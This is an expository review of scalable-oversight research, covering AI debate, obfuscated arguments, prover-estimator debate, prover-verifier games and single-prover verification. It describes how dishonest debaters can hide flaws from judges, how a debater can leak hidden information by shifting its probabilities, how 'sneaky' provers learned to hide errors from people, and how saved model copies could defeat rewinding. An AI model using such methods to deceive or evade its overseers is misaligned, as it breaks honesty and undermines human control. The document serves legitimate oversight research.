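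One example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Suppose Alice discards a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

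Small errors in the probabilities of human answers can add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a Lipschitz condition, which requires that shifting every such probability by at most some small amount shifts the probability of the final result by at most K times that amount. Suppose a plan succeeds only if raters approve all 100 of its steps, and each approval is almost certain. Lowering every approval probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers the chance of success by nearly 10 points, so K is about 100.

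The verifier needs O(K²) human judgements because it must detect errors of about 1/K, and estimating a probability ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many samples. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed step, and Alice loses if the raters' share differs from her estimate by 1/600 or more. A practical version would have to allow much rougher estimates.

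### The cost of writing everything out

Both versions require Alice to be able to write down a complete argument that people could check step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful model may reach correct answers for which no such argument of feasible length exists. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned shortcuts in training. If Alice is such a model and solves a problem in a million steps, each of which would take another million steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a trillion steps. Alice could instead write out her million steps, let Bob choose one, and expand only that one, for a total of two million. This works only if Bob can tell which of her steps is wrong.

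### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often can't find the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument. They call a false argument obfuscated if neither debater can feasibly locate its flaw, even if both know that it exists. Their example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range.

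Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form, so they didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. They were more worried by their experiments with physics problems, in which expert debaters argued before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments.

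They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks some statement A that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Alice doesn't need to know which. She can split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

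Suppose she makes 1,000 subclaims and one is false. If Bob picks one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. He may know from other evidence that her conclusion is wrong, but he can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, and a single error could invalidate them. Barnes and Christiano show two with around 30 statements each, although they had worked out less than half of either. In these two arguments, the largest disagreement over a final statement was between probabilities of almost 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

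They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, where a prover writes out a full proof and a verifier checks it with the help of coin tosses. This is far less than NEXP. It leaves out much of what experts know from experience, since an expert may be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could check.

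### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false subclaim, only to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. The main theorem of the first version contained an error in how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and joined as authors of the corrected version of July 2026. Its protocol runs as follows:

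1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The verifier compares the probability that these estimates imply for the claim with Bob's earlier estimate, using a random draw. On average, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named its direction correctly, and loses in proportion if she didn't.
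5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so if Bob lies early on, he loses more when Alice exposes him than he gained by lying.

In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob can give each a probability of 0.999. If he treats them as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so he can doubt the conclusion without rejecting any particular subclaim. Alice must show which estimate is wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.999 is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero.

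This is a simplification, because Bob knows that one subclaim is false, so the probability that all of them hold is 0, not 0.37. The protocol lets him express this with a joint distribution in which each of the 1,000 subclaims is the only false one with probability 1/1,000. But he would need to give a probability for each of the 2^1000 combinations of true and false subclaims. In the theorem, Alice therefore splits claims into a few parts at a time. With ten two-way splits, Bob's estimates along any path would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, up to 0.999.

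### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause only small errors about its conclusion. The 2026 definition measures this with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, their error probabilities can add up, so ρ is q.

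Only completeness depends on stability. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way of breaking down the claim, she can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, however powerful Bob is. Soundness means that for every strategy Alice might use, some estimator of limited size keeps her average reward to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. An unstable argument may therefore fail even when it is true, but Alice doesn't benefit from obfuscation. The soundness bound is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on each one.

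The estimator's circuit has size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²), where n is the length of the input, and each gate may query Alice's strategy. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims at a time but about 10 billion for ten, so q must stay small and fixed.

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an online summary of the first version. She praised the mathematics but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a protocol can always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty, in her view, is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol did this for her original examples. She also said that the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step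 to be correct.

Irving agreed. He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, since experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He added that honest arguments must also be compact, and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. He told another reader that the debaters must have similar knowledge and abilities, because a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

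Barnes's objection still largely holds after the correction. The new definition no longer excludes arguments that depend on every step, but it helps them little. With ten two-way splits and ρ = 2, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/2,048, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, here 1,024, to get a useful signal. Picking one of 1,024 subclaims at random does about as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

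### What training has to achieve

The debate theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, or that the players answer correctly at equilibrium. The guarantees help only if training produces players who use these strategies, which the theorems don't show. The soundness of an interactive proof, by contrast, holds against every dishonest prover. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate shows only that a small enough Bob exists. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody could run this construction in practice, because it needs the answers that the debate is meant to find.

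The equilibrium result assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. At every such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if each condition on her arguments fails for at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 2 and d = 10 rounds, each condition can fail on at most about one question in 200,000. Training must also bring each player's reward to within the same margin, about 0.000005, of the best possible.

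Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, to keep him close to his best reply. They say that Alice's average reward will show whether training has succeeded. But a high reward is good evidence of honesty only if Bob plays well, since a poorly trained Bob would let a dishonest Alice score highly.

Even when the verdict is correct, Alice has some freedom in how she argues. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she can use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the question. In their example, Alice uses a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe to hint that neglected maintenance is to blame. They study the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities, and let her shift every probability slightly up or down depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact.

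If the shift Δ is small enough, her chance of winning provably stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure itself outputs "yes". Yet the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until there is nothing left to reveal, just as enough tosses will show which way a slightly loaded coin leans. With K = 1, the permitted shift is below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 after roughly six million steps. The proof assumes that the hidden fact is uncertain beforehand and that no step is almost certain to go one way.

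As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last W rounds as well as any single report. An unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one who steadily shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more, where d is now about 150K, wins with probability at most 1/150. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the verifier more to check. The average also reveals only a steady bias. Shifts that alternated in direction, in a pattern the reader knows, would cancel out and could carry just as much information.

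## Checking a single prover, in training and in theory

The guarantees of debate depend on a second model that argues well. Other researchers have returned to the original arrangement of one prover and one verifier. Some train the verifier along with the prover, while others fix the verifier in advance and ask which tasks it can check, including tasks that depend on human judgement.

### Prover-verifier games

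In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained two neural networks together on yes-or-no questions. The verifier, which is too weak to answer reliably alone, reads a message from the prover and then answers. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. The two networks therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

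The aim is a verifier that accepts only messages it can check. Whether the game's equilibria have this property depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies.

| Order of play | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits, and the question comes later | Completeness and soundness both hold |
| Both commit at once, and the question comes later | Both may hold, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
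| Prover commits before the verifier | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier sees the question before committing | The verifier adopts the right answer without checking anything |

If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its messages. Any difference between messages about true and false claims would help the verifier reject the false ones, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier commits first, it can require evidence it can check, which the prover must supply to have its claim accepted. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with the prover sending useless messages and the verifier ignoring them, because neither has a reason to change alone.

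In one experiment, each 10-by-10-pixel image contained a small red or blue plus sign. The prover always argued for the same colour, and the verifier could inspect only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when it was that colour, and otherwise the location of the most misleading patch. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and tried to fool it by training the prover further and by searching directly for persuasive messages. The verifier still accepted every true claim. Its yes answers were correct 100 per cent of the time against the retrained prover and 99 per cent of the time against the searched messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected no false claims.

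These tests are weaker than a soundness proof. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept false proofs that their search did not find.

Their prover sends one message and the verifier cannot ask it questions, so the game resembles a written proof more than a conversation. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) extends the approach to verifiers that learn to question one or more provers. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), *Neural Interactive Proofs* and the 2021 paper both study when the equilibria of such games correspond to valid proof systems.

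### Making solutions easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger model to play two roles. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from the solutions of all earlier rounds.

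Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful ones more accurately, even though the training had targeted a small model. But they judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the training had also produced a model that was better at hiding errors from people.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first gives perfect completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the prover can implement any function from problems to solutions. No method is guaranteed to find such an equilibrium with neural networks. In practice, they aim for a verifier that resists provers from the same model family, and they test it against a limited set of attacks.

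The readable solutions were also less often correct. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that Kirchner's prover was 60 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answers.

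In Kim and Lee's experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9 per cent right. A single prover trained in the style of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor score. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting model preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, so the verifier still has to catch the 43 per cent that are wrong.

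### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train only the prover. The verifier is a fixed program whose soundness follows from a mathematical proof.

Suppose, for example, that a model says the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and gives the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. The verifier checks the subtraction and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A wrong answer cannot pass this check, however the model was trained.

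Training affects only completeness, which is how often the model can prove its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that soundness holds against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over a distribution of questions. A poorly trained model may therefore fail to prove true claims, but it can't get false ones accepted more often than the soundness bound allows.

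The approach works only for tasks that already have an interactive proof, which leaves out those that depend on human judgement.

### Doing without the second debater

Doubly-efficient debate handles such tasks by treating human judgement as an oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a single prover could do the same. They object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful.

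Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater who can write out the full argument wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The need for an honest debater is harder to avoid, since the debate theorems provide no guarantee if both models deceive the judge.

A single prover cannot replace debate in every case. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system works for all computations that consult an oracle. For example, a computation might ask an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yes answers is odd. Changing any one answer flips the result, so a dishonest prover needs to falsify only one. A verifier who rechecks 500 answers at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. To be nearly certain of finding it, the verifier would have to recheck almost all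 the answers, whereas in a debate the opponent would point out the false one.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation. They call it ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which stops it from changing the record later.
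2. The prover shows that it knows a record with this fingerprint, and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The answers are now ordinary data, so existing proof methods work without an oracle.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because fewer errors could not have changed the output. The chance that q random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most (1 − ε)^q. With ε at 1 per cent and 500 checks, that chance is at most about 0.7 per cent. This bound is the same whether the computation uses 10,000 answers or 10 million.

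The fingerprint protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that needs no cryptography and is sound against provers with unlimited power, but its verifier's work grows with the number of oracle questions.

They regard robustness as a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn means little. They suggest that asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make more tasks robust. Majority answers help against scattered mistakes, but much less against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose ten people judge each of the 1,000 clauses in a contract, and all ten say that one clause is misleading. The prover can hide that clause by changing six of the 10,000 answers, and 500 random checks would miss all six about 74 per cent of the time. Spot checks therefore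 work better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as an average over studies, than for searches for a single serious flaw.

Chen and colleagues describe a second method for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier checks the two against the oracle at a single random point, which is enough for the same reason as in sum-check. A database can be turned into such an oracle, although computing its value at a random point may require reading every entry. There is no known way to turn human judgement into one.

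Both routes assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a model on a task that nobody knows how to specify.

### Rewinding the prover

Cryptography also relies on unproven assumptions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) warn that AI is bringing these assumptions under closer scrutiny. For example, if recent AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis are correct, there is a faster algorithm for a problem behind widely used encryption. Their protocol replaces the fingerprint with the ability to save a model's state and restore it later, which people can do with AI models but not with ordinary opponents.

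The prover computes its record but does not send it. Each time the verifier wants an entry, it restores the prover to its state just after fixing the record and asks for only that entry. The prover has no memory of the verifier's other questions, so it can't adapt its answer to them. Cross-examination in debate uses saved copies for the same purpose.

The resulting proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, if the computation is robust and the prover has no storage that rewinding doesn't reset. The guarantee would fail if a model could write notes to an outside file or leave messages for its restored copies. For AI agents with internet access, the verifier would have to close every such channel.

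Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the handwritten-digit classifier that served as judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Their computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether it labeled most of them as a given digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million. For every number tested, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

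| Number of pixel sets | Verifier's queries | Verifier's time, relative to running the computation | Prover's time, relative to running the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4 times | 65 times |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier saved time only above about seven million pixel sets, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation. Both results might be better in practice, because the experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table. If each query took a person several minutes, the saving in queries would matter far more than the overhead.

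The test was easy in other respects. Guan and colleagues chose images for which about 30 per cent of the answers could be wrong without changing the result. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many pixel sets itself. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but their test had no such questions. Their timings also assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, although restoring a large model requires copying its state before every query.

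### When people carry out checks wrongly

In these protocols, human judgements define the right answers, and a program is the verifier. Zhang and colleagues instead make a person the verifier and allow for mistakes in carrying out the checks.

The person puts a series of questions to one language model and checks each reply. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes each check with probability at most

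1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed for the product of these bounds to fall to a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim within that limit, however the model adapts its replies. But a true claim must also pass every check. If an honest model replies adequately with probability at least a each time, the chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least (ac)^n.

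Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If the schedule has a single conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If the organiser does 90 per cent of checks correctly, they must require 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a flawed schedule to 5 per cent, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then practically zero. If the organiser errs only once in 1,000 checks, 299 passed checks are enough, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is still about 74 per cent, even if the model always replies adequately.

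Checks that catch more errors make the method practical. To check a claimed product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product passes each check with probability at most one half. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, five checks limit false acceptances to 3.3 per cent and accept a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. Doing the full multiplication once, with the same total effort, allows up to 6.2 per cent false acceptances because people make more mistakes in the longer calculation. These error rates depend on assumptions. If the full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it allows at most 3.4 per cent false acceptances, which also meets the 5 per cent limit.

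The experiments used a second language model in place of the person, and it chose its own questions instead of following the prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, the verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted without revision 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones.

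Nobody has yet measured how reliably people do the checks the theorems require. An average success rate would not be enough, because c must hold for every reply a dishonest model might give, including accurate evidence arranged to make the check harder.
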